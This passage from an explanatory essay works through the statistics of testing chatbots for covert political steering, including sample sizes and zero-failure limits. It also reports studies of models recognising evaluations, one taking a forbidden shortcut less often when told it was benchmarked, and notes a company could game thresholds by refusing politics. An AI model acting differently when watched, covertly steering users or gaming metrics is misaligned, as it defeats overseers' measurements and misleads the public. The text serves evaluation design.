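Finding no significant shift doesn't show that the shift is small, since the trial may just have had too few people. The example therefore requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 3 points. With 1,090 people per group, the interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the measured shift, so a model passes only if the measured shift is below 0.9. With 9,800 per group, it passes if the measured shift is below 2.3.

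| True shift | Chance of passing with 1,090 per group | Chance of passing with 9,800 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 1 point | 46% | Almost 100% |
| 2 points | 15% | 80% |
| 3 points | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Both trials are equally likely to reject a model that shifts opinion by 3 points, but the smaller one would also reject more than half of the models that shift it by only 1 point. Velez and colleagues paid participants at most about $56 each for eight weeks of conversations and surveys. At that rate, participant fees for the larger trial would come to about $1.1 million.

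A 3-point threshold may be too high when elections are at stake. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to plan around the smallest difference that would matter, rather than the smallest they could detect. Three points is less than half of what a professional canvasser achieves, but a point on an opinion scale can correspond to more than a point of vote share. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and support by 21 percentage points. If the two move roughly in proportion, a shift of 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 could change about 7% of votes. A regulator worried about elections would therefore have good reason to pay for the larger trial and lower the threshold to 1 point. A perfectly neutral model would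 then have an 80% chance of passing.

Opposite shifts can also cancel out in an average. If a flattering chatbot pushed supporters of rent control 5 points further in favour and an equal number of opponents 5 points further against, the average shift would be zero, so analysts should also look at each group separately.

### Three thousand conversations without a failure

Suppose graders read 3,000 independent test conversations and find no steering. If the true rate of steering is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model steers in at most about one conversation in a thousand. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives the same estimate.) A chatbot that has ten million political conversations a month could still steer in about 10,000 of them.

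The 0.1% upper limit holds only if the runs are independent. Testers often write 100 scenarios and run each one 30 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, those 3,000 runs contain no more information than 100 runs would, and the upper limit rises to about 3%.

Requiring zero failures also means that good models often fail. A model that steers in only one conversation in 5,000 would pass 55% of the time. The second chance in the example's failure condition raises this to 80%, but it also nearly doubles the chance that a model with a rate of one in a thousand passes, from 5% to almost 10%. Testers could instead allow at most one failure in about 4,740 conversations. The better model would then pass 75% of the time, and the worse one 5% of the time.

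### Models that can recognise a test

These calculations apply only to conversations in which the model behaves as it did in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

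A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, and if it does, it may behave better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when its instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. In the same study, telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially.

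Testers therefore can't correct for the problem by adding a fixed margin to a model's score. Anthropic reported that awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

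The 0.1% limit can be badly wrong if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model steers in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it treats 300 of the 3,000 test conversations as real, and graders have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 99%, it treats only 30 as real, and there is a 74% chance that graders find no steering, although its rate in real use is ten times the limit.

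The trial with human participants is harder for a model to recognise, because participants bring their own questions. But the company could still change the chatbot's instructions the day after the trial ends. To guard against both problems, auditors need to keep checking real conversations, with users' consent. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. Their chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who read 100 at random would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one example. The auditor would still have had to recognise the remark as steering rather than help.

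### When the model passes and people reason worse

Suppose a chatbot meets both thresholds in real use too. Every evening a man asks it for a balanced summary of the news, and it never pushes him towards a side. After three years he has lost the habit of checking claims himself. If the same happens to millions of people, public reasoning declines while the chatbot still meets both thresholds. The link between the first two rows is the weakest, since neither set of persuasion experiments tested whether people reason better when nobody steers them. A company could even meet the thresholds by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, which would be a simple case of Goodhart's law.

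The regulator therefore needs a second indicator, which measures people instead of models. Each year, 1,000 randomly chosen adults could judge whether the evidence supports each of 20 short claims about public questions, without using AI or a search engine. By the same formula as before, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 400 people a year would be enough to detect a 3-point fall. The claims would have to be new each year but equally difficult, and writing them would be harder than recruiting the participants.

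There is some evidence that people start from a low level. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants judged a whole conversation rather than individual claims, so this result can't serve as a baseline for the claim-sorting test, but researchers could repeat the measurement every year as a check on that test.

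If the model passes and the public score falls, the regulator should conclude that the target is not protecting the outcome, but not that the chatbot caused the fall, because schools, social media or other companies' models might be responsible. Contribution analysis would help to compare these explanations, and a trial that paid some people to go without AI for six months would help more. If AI turned out to be the cause, the regulator would have to change the third row, perhaps by requiring chatbots to invite users to judge a claim before giving an answer. Lowering the threshold from 3 points to 1 would be a mistake, because steering was not the problem.

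If the model fails and the public score holds steady, the regulator should suspend the model anyway, because a national average can't show that one chatbot is harmless. If a tenth of adults use the chatbot and their scores fall by 5 points, the average falls by only half a point, which a survey of 1,000 people would probably miss. Steering can also change votes without making anyone worse at weighing evidence. The regulator should publish both rules before the first test, or a company whose model fails will be able to cite the steady public score in its defence.

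### Working backwards in four layers

The seven steps begin with an aspiration already chosen. A writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes a way of choosing one in four layers. The layers are what a good future looks like, what most threatens it, what would have to exist to counter those threats, and what people can do now to make those things exist. The writer had been missing the third layer and found that filling it in made it much clearer which research would help.

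In the writer's own version, a good future is one where individuals and society can keep improving themselves. The main threats to it are catastrophic terrorism, a small group seizing power, and people gradually losing their influence to AI. Countering them would take AI systems that individuals control and that serve many different groups, pursue each person's own interests and leave people able to make real choices. Society would also need better defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

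The four layers help a planner decide what to work on, but they include no measure, date or owner, so they can't show whether the work has succeeded. The writer is least sure how to define AI that leaves people able to make real choices, which is close to the aspiration in the worked example. The planner could put that item in the first row of the table and then work through the other six steps.

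Because the writer listed several threats together, they noticed that giving individuals control of powerful AI would also make terrorism easier, and added better defences to the list. The table's single chain of seven steps can hide conflicts like this. In the worked example, auditors catch steering by reading real political conversations, which could show a government regulator what citizens think. A planner who had listed the threats first might have thought of state surveillance and given the conversations to an independent auditor who reports only the number of failures.
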